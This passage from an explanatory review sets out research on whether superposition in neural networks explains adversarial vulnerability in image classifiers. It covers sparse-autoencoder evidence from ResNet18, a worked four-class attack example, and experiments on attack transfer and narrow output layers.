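Sparsity changes the inputs as well as the amount of superposition, which complicates the first result. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should make attacks harder because they leave fewer ReLUs active, so the true effect of superposition may be larger than measured. The amount of superposition also doesn't fully explain vulnerability. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than others with similar numbers of features per dimension, and vulnerability dropped temporarily when features formed opposite pairs. The drop may occur because the paired features overlap only negatively, so activating one can suppress the other but cannot make it appear present.

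Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because nobody can measure or control superposition there. They used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy and found that autoencoders with the same number of active latents reconstructed more robust models better. Gorton and Lewis know of no other explanation, but activations that vary mainly along a few dimensions would also be easier to reconstruct. Attacked images also activated more latents than normal ones. In the last group of layers, a multi-step attack raised the average number from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. (They later corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference between normal and attacked images.)

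A more specific test is whether the overlaps between directions predict what an attack will change. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks to identify the class with the most evidence in an artificial input. They could compute the correct class after any change to the input, so they could count an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct class.

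A hand-built example with four classes in two dimensions shows how such an attack works. Suppose cat and lamp share one dimension with opposite signs, and car and boat share the other in the same way. The network's cat score is the evidence for a cat minus the evidence for a lamp, and its car score is the evidence for a car minus the evidence for a boat.

| | Cat | Lamp | Car | Boat | Cat score | Car score |
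|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original evidence | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| after the attack | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The network's answer changes from cat to car, although the evidence for a cat is still the strongest. Half of the attack's effect comes from lamp and boat, which are unrelated to the choice between cat and car. In general, the most efficient attack changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and the difference between the two classes' reading directions.

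Stevinson and colleagues found attacks by following gradients, and these attacks closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of their networks were linear, which forces the gradient to point in roughly the predicted direction. Their controls are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When they kept one class perpendicular to the others, attacks between the remaining classes left its inputs unchanged.

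Superposition could also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Networks trained on independent features arranged their feature directions differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98 per cent transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that made a classifier mistake a truck for a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. With ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on the classes not involved in the attack was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Part of this difference arises because, with two dimensions, the changes in all ten scores depend on only two numbers. The narrowest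 networks were also less accurate on normal images, at 59 per cent compared with 89 per cent. But in networks without a narrow layer, the correlation also rose from 0.14 to 0.79 when stronger weight decay made their activations vary along fewer dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Attacks on the image classifiers still succeeded when the last layer had ten dimensions for ten classes, so the attacks did not depend on that layer having too few dimensions. They may have exploited superposition in earlier layers or a different weakness. The experiments measured overlaps only at the output, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities.
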